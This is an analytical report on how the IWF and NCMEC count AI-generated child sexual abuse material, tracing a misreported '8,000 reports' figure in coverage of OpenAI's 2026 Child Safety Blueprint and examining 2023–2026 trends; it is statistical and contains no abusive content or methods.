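# The data on AI-generated child sexual abuse material around OpenAI's 2026 Child Safety Blueprint

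## What is being counted, and by whom?

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images, videos or other files that show the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. Since 2023, hotlines have also found CSAM that offenders made with generative AI, software that produces new pictures, video, sound or text on request. Journalists and legislators take most of their figures on the subject from two organisations. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, finds, assesses and removes CSAM worldwide. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must by law report CSAM they become aware of.

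In April 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its Child Safety Blueprint, a set of policy proposals on AI-enabled child sexual exploitation. News coverage of the document cited more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first half of 2025, but the IWF had counted 8,029 images and videos, not reports, over the whole year. The mistake is easy to make because both organisations count several different things and each uses "report" in a technical sense.

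### What the term covers

The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) defines AI-generated CSAM as image or video content created entirely by generative AI or with its assistance. A scholarly overview, *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), uses nearly the same definition, covering any sexually explicit visual depiction of a child created or edited with AI techniques. Both definitions include a picture of a child who does not exist and a school photograph of a real child that a classmate has put through a nudify app, which uses AI to turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes.

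Statistics about AI and child exploitation often reach wider than either definition, and put four different things into one total.

Wholly synthetic imagery shows no particular child, but the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that such imagery often draws on real children's faces or bodies, if not in the picture then in the data that developers or offenders used to train the system.

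Altered pictures begin with a photograph or video of a real child. The original may be innocent, or it may record earlier abuse. Either way, police could in principle find the child.

The AI statistics also include reports of old CSAM found in training data. Developers train image systems on very large collections of pictures, and a company that checks its collection may find abuse material and report it. These reports are counted as AI-related because of where the company found the files, even if AI played no part in making them, and they can outnumber all other AI-related reports. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, while a second version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives "more than 400,000" for the same year. The gap matches the 1.1 million reports that came from one company's checks of its training data.

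Some reports involve only attempts or text. A user asks an AI service for abuse imagery and the service refuses, or a user steers a chatbot into a sexual conversation about a child. The company may report the user, and police may have good reason to want the report, even if AI never produced an image. NCMEC has separate categories for attempts to generate material and for chat-based exploitation, and states that not every AI-related report involves the creation or sharing of AI-generated CSAM.

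British law also distinguishes images by how they look. The National Crime Agency's *Child sexual abuse material generated by artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any indecent "photograph or pseudo photograph" of a child. An AI image that could pass for a photograph therefore has the same legal standing as one. Cartoons, drawings and obviously computer-made pictures are "prohibited images" under a different law, the Coroners and Justice Act 2009. They are also illegal, but the IWF counts them separately and does not include them in its figures for "realistic" AI imagery.

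### How the IWF finds and grades material

The IWF is a small operation. According to its *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, 17 analysts search the internet and handle tips, 14 assessors grade individual images and videos, and a quality assurance team of five, under a different director, checks the results.

Since 2014, UK hotline staff have been allowed to search for CSAM themselves instead of waiting for the public to report it. The IWF's *Where Our Reports Come From* gives a 2025 total of 451,210 reports assessed, of which 287,273, or 64%, came from the analysts' own searches. Almost all of those proved criminal, because an analyst opens such a report on finding a page that appears to qualify. Of the 153,485 reports that came from the public, police, companies and other hotlines, only 15% led to action. Often the page had already gone or the IWF had dealt with it before, and many members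 of the public report adult pornography whose performers look young. The analysts' searches produced about 92% of the 311,610 reports that the IWF confirmed as criminal.

An IWF total is therefore mostly a record of what a few people found in the places where they looked. The IWF acknowledges that its count of AI videos depends partly on where analysts search and what the public sends in. If the team spent twice as long on sites that carry AI material, the count would probably rise even if the amount online stayed the same. The analysts also cannot see material sent through end-to-end encrypted messaging, which only the sender and recipient can read.

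Once an analyst has confirmed that material is criminal, an assessor gives it one of the three grades in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal. Category B covers other sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images. The assessor grades each file by the most severe content in it. For an image, the assessor also records the apparent age and sex of each child. The IWF records no details of individual children for videos, which may last from a few seconds to more than an hour, partly to spare staff from watching them closely.

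In October 2025 the IWF began to grade a further class of "exploitative" images, which do not meet the threshold and are not counted as CSAM in the published totals. These images sexualise a child without breaking UK law, or show someone who is very probably a child but whose age nobody can confirm. IWF staff placed more than 72,000 images in this class in just over two months.

### What companies send to the CyberTipline

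NCMEC mostly works from reports it receives. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 21.3 million reports for the year, all but 170,193 of them from companies. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report, but just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of those submitted more than three-quarters of the reports.

Federal law requires US companies to report suspected CSAM, online enticement of a child or child sex trafficking once they know about it. Staca Shehan, a vice president of NCMEC, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026) that the law does not require companies to look for such material, remove it after reporting it, or send NCMEC timely and substantive information. A company that scans every upload will file many reports, while one that scans nothing may file hardly any even if its service contains CSAM.

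Changes in the law can affect the numbers just as much. Until 2024 companies could choose whether to report child sex trafficking. They filed 8,480 such reports in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year in which reporting was compulsory. Shehan interprets the increase as existing trafficking coming to light, which is much more plausible than a twelvefold growth in trafficking within two years. Any steep rise in AI-related reports likewise may not mean that the underlying crime has grown as much.

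Some reports are much more useful to police than others. NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if the company has given enough information to act on, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. It calls the rest "informational" because they either lack such detail or concern a widely shared image that many people have already reported. For 2025 NCMEC lists more than 18.8 million referrals and more than 4.5 million informational reports. Together these exceed the number of reports it received that year, perhaps because one report can go to several agencies. In over 10% of the industry's reports, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had taken place.

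### Reports, webpages, items and victims

An IWF report concerns a single web address, or a submission from a young person about an image of themselves. The IWF's *Types of Reports* notes that one address may hold a single image or thousands, and that some confirmed pages hold only links, advertisements or written instructions. The 245 reports in which analysts found AI-generated material in 2024 led to 7,644 images and a few videos, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, or about 31 items per report. A CyberTipline report is one submission from a company or a member of the public, and company reports in 2025 averaged just under three files each.

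An item is one image or one video. The IWF counts a collage of many small pictures as one image. An identified victim is a real child whom investigators have traced. Police had sent NCMEC more than 465 million images and videos by March 2026, but Shehan puts the number of identified children at just over 36,000. The abuse imagery of one girl had turned up more than 1.4 million times.

An invented case shows how much the counts can differ depending on the unit. Suppose a man uses AI to turn ordinary photographs of two girls into 30 abusive images. He puts all 30 on one webpage. A stranger copies ten of them, unchanged, to an image-hosting site that gives every picture its own address, and the IWF finds all eleven pages. The man also keeps the 30 images in an account with an American company, which detects them in two batches and files a report for each. Police trace one of the girls.

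| What someone might count | Number |
|---|---|
| Offenders who made the material | 1 |
| IWF reports (one per webpage) | 11 |
| Images on those webpages, with every copy counted | 40 |
| Different images | 30 |
| CyberTipline reports | 2 |
| Files in the CyberTipline reports | 30 |
| Children shown | 2 |
| Identified victims | 1 |

Every number in the table is correct, and a headline could use any of them. Small changes in the story would change them a lot. If the man had arranged his pictures in one collage, the IWF would have recorded one image. If he had put all 30 on the hosting site, the first webpage would have become 30 webpages and 30 reports. The second case is plausible, since the IWF says that image hosts, which often give each image its own address, supply the largest share of what its searches find.

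The number of identified victims is an especially awkward measure for AI material, because a wholly synthetic child can never be identified, and a survivor whose old abuse images an offender has reworked may have been on the list for years. NCMEC's figure of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM is therefore a poor guide to the number of files in circulation, but it is one of the few numbers in this field that refers to actual children.

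### Hash matching

Companies and hotlines could not look at tens of millions of files one by one, and many are copies. NCMEC found that 48% of the 29.4 million images and 28% of the videos that companies sent to the CyberTipline in 2025 were unique.

Hash matching identifies the copies. A program converts a file into a short string of letters and numbers, called a hash, which serves as a fingerprint, and identical files always produce the same hash. Once a person has assessed an image, a computer can recognise it among new uploads by comparing their hashes with a list of known ones, without anyone viewing the image again. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share. By the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. The IWF added 317,101 new images and videos to its own list that year,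 according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

With the exact hashes that the IWF describes, even a tiny change to a file produces a different fingerprint. Other systems use "perceptual" hashes, which can still match two versions of a picture that differ slightly. Neither kind can recognise an image that nobody has assessed before, because the list contains nothing to compare it with. Hash matching has always missed new photographs of abuse for this reason, and generative AI adds to the problem because it can produce a new file at every request. If a company relies on hash matching alone, its reports will lean towards older material and miss AI-generated files until someone has found and graded a first copy.

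### Telling AI imagery from photographs

Finding a file does not settle how someone made it. In the first weeks in which the IWF received reports of suspected AI material, between 24 May and 30 June 2023, its analysts investigated 29 webpages and confirmed AI-generated abuse imagery on seven, as INHOPE's *IWF Confirms Identification of AI-generated CSAM* records. (INHOPE is the international network of hotlines.)

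At that stage, analysts could sometimes recognise AI images by their appearance, which tended to be glossy and too perfect. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that this no longer worked in 2025, when many AI images were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. Its account of the 2024 figures says that analysts recorded an item as AI-generated only if its source or its metadata, the technical information stored with a file, suggested that it was, and recorded everything else as real. The IWF concluded that it could have seen more AI items than it had recorded, and that such mistakes would become more likely as the technology improved.

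The rule makes sense for a hotline. Dismissing a photograph of a child in danger as synthetic would be a much worse error than treating a synthetic image as real, and under UK law the IWF can have a realistic image removed whatever its origin. But the rule makes the AI count a minimum, and probably a skewed one. By 2026 the IWF was saying that its analysts often recognise an item as synthetic only because they know the victim it shows. If so, they are more likely to identify AI imagery of well-known survivors than a convincing picture of a child they have never seen, whether that child is imaginary or real.

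Even a low error rate could substantially change the count of AI images. The IWF recorded 449,298 images as CSAM in 2025 and classed 4,586 of them, about 1%, as realistic AI imagery. If 1% of the rest were also AI-made, a rate chosen only for illustration, the number of AI images would roughly double, to about 9,000.

American figures have a similar weakness at an earlier stage, when a company fills in the form. Since October 2023, the CyberTipline form has let companies mark individual files as AI-generated (a separate "Generative AI" checkbox, which applies to the whole report, is ambiguous). From January 2023 to December 2025, companies marked just over 11,000 images and videos as AI-generated. Among files in CyberTipline reports from the same three years, NCMEC's own staff classed more than 158,000 as AI-generated, about fourteen times as many.

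## Where does the figure of 8,000 reports come from?

On 9 April 2026, at least three technology news sites covered OpenAI's blueprint and cited the same statistic from the IWF. eWeek's *OpenAI Launches ‘Child Safety Blueprint’ Amid Surge in AI-Generated Abuse* (2026) gives the statistic as more than 8,000 reports of AI-generated abuse content logged by the IWF in the first half of 2025, 14% more than the year before. It credits the claim to another news site, TechCrunch.

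The number and the percentage match the IWF's count of images and videos for all of 2025, which it had released about two weeks earlier.

### The count of 8,029

On 24 March 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) published *Harm without limits*, a report on AI-generated CSAM. According to the accompanying press release, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos of realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, a 14% increase on the previous year.

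Readers can check the percentage against the equivalent total for 2024, which the IWF had already given as 7,063. The difference is 966 items, or 13.7% of the 2024 total, which rounds to 14%.

For 2025, the IWF lists 4,586 realistic AI images and, separately, 3,443 AI videos. These add up to exactly 8,029, so the figure is a count of items.

The 14% increase excludes drawings, cartoons and other "prohibited" images. The IWF acted on 581 AI-generated items of that kind in 2024 and 82 in 2025. Including them brings the totals to 7,644 in 2024 and 8,111 in 2025, an increase of about 6%.

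The IWF also gives a combined total of 15,036 AI-generated items for 2024 and 2025, which is 56 fewer than the sum of its yearly counts, 7,063 and 8,029. It doesn't explain the difference. If staff had removed 56 items from the 2024 count after a later check, the increase would be nearer 15%, so the published 14% almost certainly uses the original 7,063.

### What the IWF published for the first half of 2025

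The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) did release figures for January to June 2025, but they are very different from those in the press. *IWF urges for ‘loophole’ to be closed in proposed EU laws* (2025), a press release of 11 July, reports that analysts found AI-generated abuse imagery on 210 webpages in those six months, up from 42 in the same months of 2024. They also found 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos, up from two a year earlier, and placed 1,006 of them in Category A. The release gives no total for still images.

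Those 210 webpages amount to about 210 reports, since the IWF describes the change from 42 to 210 as a 400% rise in confirmed reports. The press figure for the same period is therefore too high by a factor of about 38.

The claim is wrong about the period as well as the unit, because the video counts show that analysts could not have found 8,000 items by the end of June. The IWF found 1,286 of the year's 3,443 AI videos in the first half and therefore 2,157 in the second. Subtracting those 2,157 from the year's total of 8,029 images and videos leaves 5,872, which the IWF could have reached by June only if it had found all the year's AI images in the first six months. This calculation assumes that staff did not greatly revise the half-year video count afterwards.

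The table sets the press version beside the figures that the IWF published for 2025.

| Published | Period covered | Unit | Count | Same period in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | January to June 2025 | Webpages with AI imagery | 210 | 42 | up 400% |
| July 2025 | January to June 2025 | AI videos | 1,286 | 2 | 643 times as many |
| November 2025 | January to October 2025 | AI reports | 426 | 199 | up 114% |
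| March 2026 | All of 2025 | Realistic AI images and videos | 8,029 | 7,063 | up 14% |
| April 2026 | All of 2025 | Reports with realistic AI imagery | 491 | 193 | up 154% |
| Press version, April 2026 | January to June 2025 | "Reports" | more than 8,000 | none given | up 14% |

The November figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). They are inconsistent with the full-year count, because they show 199 confirmed reports in ten months of 2024 and the full-year count shows only 193. The two counts probably have different scopes. The 193 reports cover only realistic imagery, and adding the 52 reports of prohibited imagery brings the IWF's 2024 total to 245. The figure of 199 is plausible if the November comparison includes both kinds. Because the scopes may differ, subtracting 426 from 491 would not reliably give the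 number of reports for November and December.

The full-year count of reports appeared too late for the journalists who covered the blueprint. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) is dated 27 April, a few days after the annual report that contained the count. A reporter who wanted a number of reports on 9 April could have used the November figure of 426 or the July figure of 210 webpages.

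### How the claim spread

Two other sites published nearly the same sentence as eWeek on the same day. TechBriefly's *OpenAI releases child safety blueprint to fight AI enabled abuse* (2026) refers to over 8,000 "instances" of AI-generated abuse content in the first half of 2025. Gülen's (2026) Dataconomy article, *OpenAI’s Child Safety Blueprint targets AI-linked risks to minors*, calls them "cases". Both attribute the number to the IWF, and neither mentions TechCrunch or any other intermediary.

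All three articles give the wrong half-year and the correct 14%, then immediately say that criminals use AI for sextortion and for writing grooming messages. They probably drew on a common source, since three writers are unlikely to have made the same mistake about the period independently. TechCrunch is the most likely source because eWeek credits it. That credit is weaker evidence of TechCrunch's exact words, because eWeek was paraphrasing and could have introduced "reports" itself.

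"Instances" is vague enough to cover images and videos, so TechBriefly's version is wrong mainly about the period. "Cases" is a worse word than "reports", because a reader may picture 8,000 police investigations or 8,000 children. Gülen, or an editor, does not seem to have checked the article's dates closely, since it also dates a group of lawsuits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model to November 2022, about a year and a half before the company released the model.

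A writer may have combined two IWF press releases, taking the period and unit from one and the numbers from the other, but this is a guess. The July 2025 release covers the first six months of that year and opens with the growth in "confirmed reports", while the March 2026 release gives the 8,029 and the 14%.

Earlier coverage may have helped to confuse the unit. *Infinite violations* (Desmarais, 2026), which Euronews published on the day of the March release, correctly gives more than 8,000 images and videos over a year. But it also says that the IWF identified them "from user reports", which is doubtful, since most of what the IWF confirms comes from its analysts' own searches. Someone summarising the article in a hurry could turn 8,000 items from user reports into 8,000 reports. That would not explain where the half-year came from, though, so the mixed press releases seem the better guess.

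Dataconomy's article still contained the error on 13 June 2026, and eWeek's still did on 24 August, more than four months after publication.

### What OpenAI's own documents contain

OpenAI's blueprint, *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), does not cite the IWF or estimate how much AI-generated CSAM exists. Readers of the coverage could easily have assumed that the figure came from OpenAI. Gülen, for example, introduces it right after a sentence about the increase in exploitation that the blueprint aims to address.

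The blueprint's only statistics concern American state law. Citing research by Enough Abuse, a US campaign against child sexual abuse, it says that 45 states had enacted laws on AI-generated or computer-edited CSAM by August 2025. Five states and the District of Columbia had no explicit provision, and more than half of the existing laws dated from 2024 and 2025. OpenAI uses these numbers to argue for updating state laws, one of the blueprint's three priorities.

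OpenAI's web announcement, *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint*, doesn't give a figure for the scale of the problem either. It says AI is "rapidly changing" how harms emerge and quotes the head of NCMEC, Michelle DeLaune, on lower barriers and increasing scale. News writers evidently supplied the figure themselves. OpenAI is not responsible for the mistake, and correcting it doesn't affect the blueprint's argument, which never relied on the figure.

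### What the error changes

The press articles greatly overstate the number of reports. They give 8,000 for half of 2025, but the IWF recorded 491 reports with realistic AI imagery in the whole year, about one-sixteenth as many. Doubling the 8,000 to get an annual rate would overstate the total by a factor of more than 30.

The press version also overstates AI's share of the IWF's work. The IWF confirmed 311,610 reports of all kinds in 2025, and about one in 630 had realistic AI imagery. If there had been 8,000 such reports in six months, they would have made up roughly one in 20 for that period, assuming that the year's reports arrived at an even pace. *Harm without limits* describes AI material as a relatively small proportion of overall reports, which the press version would contradict.

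The growth rate in the articles is also much too low. Reports with realistic AI imagery rose by 154% between 2024 and 2025, and by 400% in the half-year comparison. By the IWF's counts, these reports were a small part of the hotline's caseload but more than doubled in a year, while the articles would lead a reader to think that AI material was already a substantial part and was growing slowly.

Both growth rates are correct, 154% for reports and 14% for items. They differ because the average report contained far fewer items in 2025, about 16 (8,029 items in 491 reports) compared with about 37 in 2024 (7,063 items in 193 reports). The IWF does not explain the drop. The shift towards video may be part of it, if a page that would once have held dozens of AI stills now holds one or two clips. Offenders may also have spread their material over more addresses, or analysts may have found fewer large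 collections.

A single large collection can greatly change the item total. The count of reports started from a low base, so the 154% increase amounts to 298 extra reports in a year, and one or two newly discovered sites could account for a good share of those. The rise in reports is decent evidence that analysts are finding realistic AI imagery at more addresses than before, but much weaker evidence that two and a half times as much of it exists.

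The IWF's figure of 8,000 counts pictures and videos, while NCMEC's 1.5 million AI-related reports are submissions, most of them about training data. Calling the IWF's figure "reports" could also lead readers to compare the two directly and wrongly conclude that the American problem is nearly 200 times as large.

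## What do the Internet Watch Foundation's counts show from 2023 to 2026?

The IWF began monitoring AI-generated CSAM in early 2023 and has measured it in two ways. Its annual figures count what staff confirm in the hotline's ordinary work. For special reports in October 2023 and July 2024, analysts also took a snapshot of the AI imagery that users had posted on a dark web forum, which people can reach only with special software. The annual figures exclude these forum studies.

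According to the Internet Watch Foundation, 90% of the AI images that analysts assessed on one forum of committed offenders in 2024 were realistic enough for UK law to treat them like photographs. This sample can show what that group was making at the time, but not how much material exists elsewhere. The annual figures cover other parts of the internet. Computing's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images on internet reaching “tipping point”*, which covers IWF data from 2024, reports that 99% of the AI content analysts had found was on the publicly accessible web.

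The share of realistic files among the AI items that the IWF acted on also rose, from 92% in 2024 to 99% in 2025. Drawings, cartoons and other obviously artificial pictures almost disappeared from those items.

### Stills and videos

Between 2024 and 2025, the IWF's counts of realistic still images and videos moved in opposite directions, while the combined total grew slowly, from 7,063 items to 8,029.

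| Realistic AI imagery | 2024 | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | 7,050 | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | not in the half-year figures |
| Both | 7,063 | 8,029 | not in the half-year figures |

The 2025 counts come from the IWF's annual data. For 2024, the IWF published one total for images and videos together, so the 7,050 is that total minus the 13 videos. If some of those videos were not realistic, the number of stills would be up to 13 higher. AI stills fell by 2,464, or 35%, in 2025, although the IWF announced a 14% rise in AI material for that year. Later years should be easier to compare, because the IWF (2026) now separates reports, web addresses, images, videos and data on children in its annual report.

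The IWF compares 2023 with 2024 only by number of reports. It counted 42 reports with realistic AI imagery in 2023 and 193 in 2024. The hotline received its first reports of suspected AI material in late May 2023, so the 2023 count covers only about seven months.

Analysts first came across AI-generated abuse videos in early 2024, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The earliest were existing videos of adults that offenders had altered, and the first wholly synthetic one was crude. By 2025 realistic videos were common. The IWF reports the increase from 13 videos in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 as 26,385%, but the 2024 count is so small that 13 more videos that year would have halved the percentage. The 2025 shares are more informative. AI videos made up 5.4% of the 63,682 videos that the IWF confirmed as criminal that year, and 43% of all realistic AI items, up from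 0.2% in 2024.

### The first half of 2026

In autumn 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated abuse images in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. The Belgian broadcaster BRF's *Immer mehr KI-Bilder von Kindesmissbrauch im Netz* (2026) reports 6,310 images, 40% more than the 4,512 found in 2025.

That percentage compares six months with twelve, so it understates how much faster analysts were finding images. If they keep finding them at the same rate, the 2026 total will be 12,620, about 2.8 times the 2025 total. But the count of still images was low in 2025. The projected total is 79% above the 7,050 found in 2024, which is a smaller but still large increase.

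Pandey (2026) notes in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the half-year figures cover only still images, but also writes that analysts found more realistic AI "material" in six months than in all of 2025. Because the 2025 total was 8,029, this is true of stills and videos combined only if analysts also found more than 1,719 videos in those six months. They probably did, since they found 2,157 in the second half of 2025, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm it.

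The base of 4,512 is 74 lower than the 4,586 stills in the IWF's annual data. The IWF most likely revised the count later, perhaps after removing duplicates or reclassifying some images. Leaving out the 180 collages counted among the 4,586 would lower the total too far, and the 81 AI stills that the IWF classed as prohibited were never part of the 4,586. The IWF has made small revisions before. *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (January 2026) gives 3,440 AI videos for 2025, three fewer than the IWF's later figure. The gap hardly affects the trend, since the increase would be 38% with 4,586 as the base.

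### Severity

Assessors placed 65% of the AI videos from 2025 in Category A, the most severe grade, compared with 43% of other criminal videos. AI videos therefore made up about 8% of the Category A videos the IWF confirmed that year.

AI still images were more likely than other stills to be in Category A (23% against 15%), but also more likely to be in Category C, the least severe grade (64% against 50%). That leaves about 13% of the AI stills and 35% of the others in Category B. Nudify apps may account for some of the Category C images. Claims that AI imagery is more extreme than other CSAM fit the videos much better than the stills, because most AI stills are in the lowest grade.

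The IWF counted only 13 AI videos in 2024, far too few to establish whether the videos are becoming more severe. It reports that between 2024 and 2025 their number grew more than 550-fold in Category A, 120-fold in Category B and 180-fold in Category C. These multiples imply that the 2024 videos consisted of four in Category A, eight in Category B and one in Category C, so Category A's share would have risen from 31% to 65%.

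The share of AI videos in Category A fell during 2025, from roughly 78% in the first half (The Japan Times, 2025) to 57% in the second, although the number of Category A videos rose from 1,006 to 1,227. The second-half share comes from subtracting the half-year counts from the annual ones, which leaves 1,227 Category A videos out of 2,157, and it assumes that the IWF did not greatly revise the earlier counts. A share that drops by 21 percentage points from one half-year to the next probably depends a good deal on which collections analysts happened to find, so the full-year figure of 65% is best read as a description of the 2025 sample. The finding that AI videos were more often Category A than other videos is more reliable, because the AI share was well above the 43% for other videos in both halves.

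The Internet Watch Foundation infers from this contrast that offenders increasingly use AI to produce extreme material. That is plausible, since a person with the right software can make such a video without access to a child. The figures are counts of files, though, and one prolific offender could make hundreds. They don't measure how many offenders want Category A material, or whether the same people wanted it before AI was available.

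### Sex and age

Girls appear in 97% of the AI images from 2025 for which assessors recorded the child's sex. The IWF gives both 98% and 99% for 2024, almost certainly because it used two denominators. It counted 6,945 AI items showing girls, which is 98% of all 7,063 items and 99% of the 7,022 left after excluding 41 composite files for which assessors recorded no sex. For the first half of 2026, Pandey reports 98%. Year-to-year changes of about one percentage point mean little, because the IWF's choice of denominator can produce them.

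Girls may make up nearly as large a share of the children in other imagery, so girls' large majority in AI imagery does not show that AI has changed which children offenders target. The 2025 percentage also leaves out videos and the 180 collages, which together make up 45% of the year's AI items. The data on sex and age therefore describe little more than half of the AI items the hotline found that year.

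Children who appeared to be between 7 and 10 were the largest age group among AI images in 2025, at 44%, whereas the largest group in other imagery is 11 to 13. The IWF suggests that image generators may be worse at reproducing the physical signs of early puberty than at depicting younger children. It adds that offenders make and request AI imagery of children of all ages. If the IWF's explanation accounts for part of the difference, the difference may shrink as the software improves. Pandey's summary of the 2026 figures, that most images showed girls and children aged 7 to 13, combines the two age groups, so it doesn't show whether this has begun.

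The largest increase, 31%, was for children aged 3 to 6. If that refers to the number of images, the group's share must have roughly doubled, because the total number of AI stills fell by about a third. The IWF warns that some children may appear repeatedly in its data and that creators sometimes make large sets showing the same child, so a few such sets could account for much of the increase.

### AI material as a share of the whole

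AI-generated material is a small share of what the IWF handles, but the share varies with what is counted. In 2025 it made up 0.16% of confirmed reports, 1% of criminal images and 5.4% of criminal videos. For images and videos combined, the share was 1.6%.

AI also contributed very little to the growth in the hotline's caseload. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) opens with the claim that offenders' use of AI to make videos contributed to record levels of abuse material online. According to the article, confirmed reports of all kinds rose by 20,300, from 291,730 in 2024 to 312,030 in 2025. (The IWF's annual report later gave a slightly lower 2025 figure, 311,610.) Reports with realistic AI imagery rose by only 298 over the same period. Even if the IWF would have confirmed none of those 298 without the AI material, AI explains about 1.5% of the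 increase, and 2025 would still have been a record year without it.

This comparison relies on assessors recognising AI imagery, which they increasingly cannot do by eye. If AI had really made up a tenth of the criminal images in 2025, assessors would have missed about nine in ten of the AI images. An error that large seems unlikely for 2025, though it becomes more plausible as the software improves. A true share of 2% or 3% would be much less surprising.

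### What else could move the counts

A small shift in where analysts search could change the AI counts a lot, because AI material takes up so little of their time. Analysts averaged about 26,500 reports each in 2025. At that pace, the 491 reports with realistic AI imagery would take one analyst about a week. Pages with many AI files probably take longer than most, but spending a little more time on certain sites could still double the AI count without visibly changing the hotline's total.

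Extra searching could therefore explain a good part of the rise in AI reports, but it cannot explain the rise in videos. Analysts found 13 videos in 193 reports in 2024. If they had simply visited more pages of the same kind in 2025, that year's 491 reports would have contained about 33 videos, but they contained 3,443. Analysts may have discovered new sites that specialise in video, which would account for some of the difference, but they found large numbers in both halves of the year, so a single discovery is not enough to explain the rise. The rule for recording an item as AI-generated does not seem to have changed, and convincing AI videos had barely existed before. The move into video is the best-supported change in the series, though these counts do not show how many such videos exist.

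The fall in stills is much less certain. The average AI report contained about 37 stills in 2024 and nine in 2025, but ten fewer collections of about 250 images each could account for the entire drop. Assessors may also have mistaken some AI images for photographs. If they missed 2,464 more AI images than in the previous year, that would explain the whole drop, and it is only about one in 180 of the images they recorded as not AI-generated. Offenders may have switched from stills to videos too, but the 6,310 stills counted in early 2026 make a lasting decline in production unlikely.

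Large collections also make the 2026 increase hard to interpret. At the 2024 average of 37 stills per report, 6,310 images would come from about 170 reports, fewer than the IWF confirmed in an average half of 2025. At the 2025 average, they would come from about 680 reports, nearly three times that half-year figure. The image count therefore can't be used to tell whether AI stills have spread to more places or analysts found several very large collections. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) provides a small piece of outside evidence that does not depend on analysts' searches. It gives 420 reports from children about apparently faked images of themselves in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025, though not all of those images necessarily involved AI.

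Because misclassification mostly makes the AI count too low, a rise in recorded AI stills is more believable than a fall of the same size, provided that analysts have not greatly changed where they search. BRF reports that offenders often use AI to alter real recordings beyond recognition, so even some files correctly labelled as AI may be evidence of real abuse that was filmed.

The counts also exclude material that offenders keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted networks, which the Internet Watch Foundation believes is a substantial proportion of AI-generated CSAM. They don't include the AI models used to make the material either. In December 2025, analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 customised models, some of which could imitate known victims.

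## What is in the 1.5 million AI-related reports made in the United States in 2025?

NCMEC has tracked AI-related reports to its CyberTipline since January 2023. A report can count as AI-related without involving any AI-made material. NCMEC counted 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is 22 times the 2024 figure and about 7% of all reports the CyberTipline received that year.

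Nearly three-quarters of the 1.5 million reports came from Amazon AI Services, an account Amazon uses to report material it finds while scanning data for its AI projects. In April 2026, Amazon announced that it had withdrawn almost all of those reports as false alarms. That leaves about 400,000 reports, and NCMEC cannot tell what role AI played in half of them.

### The breakdown for 2025

NCMEC first broke down the total in a blog post, *The Work Never Stops*, on 31 March 2026. The table uses the post's categories, with a later figure for the unclear reports. NCMEC gives every count as "more than" a round number, and the percentages are shares of the sum of the rows.

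| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 | Share of all | Share without Amazon AI Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 | 73% | – |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 | 0.8% | 3% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Users attempting to generate CSAM with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 | 2% | 8% |
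| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file, without text prompts | 145,000 | 10% | 37% |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| AI involved in some way, but unclear how | 200,000 | 13% | 50% |

In March NCMEC put the unclear reports at 133,000, which brings the sum of the rows to 1.43 million, about 70,000 short of the stated total. By August 2026 NCMEC had raised the figure to more than 200,000 without changing the other categories, which brings the sum to 1.497 million. The later figure is almost certainly better, but it makes the data look worse because the unclear share of the non-Amazon reports rises from 40% to 50%.

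Based on the breakdown, anywhere from 7,000 to 385,000 of the reports could involve AI-generated CSAM. The lower figure counts only the reports of users generating or possessing it, which are the only ones clearly about such material. The upper figure counts every report outside the training-data rows, including attempts that may have failed and chats that may have produced no picture. Most of the range comes from two rows, the 200,000 unclear reports and the 145,000 about files without prompts.

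NCMEC has described the 145,000 reports in three ways. Its page on generative AI says users employed AI "to engage or alter a CSAM file without text prompts included". Its March blog post omits "engage" and says they used AI to "alter or manipulate" CSAM files without prompts. NCMEC's annual CyberTipline report adds the 145,000 to the 7,000 and the 30,000, and describes the total of 182,000 as involving offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated CSAM.

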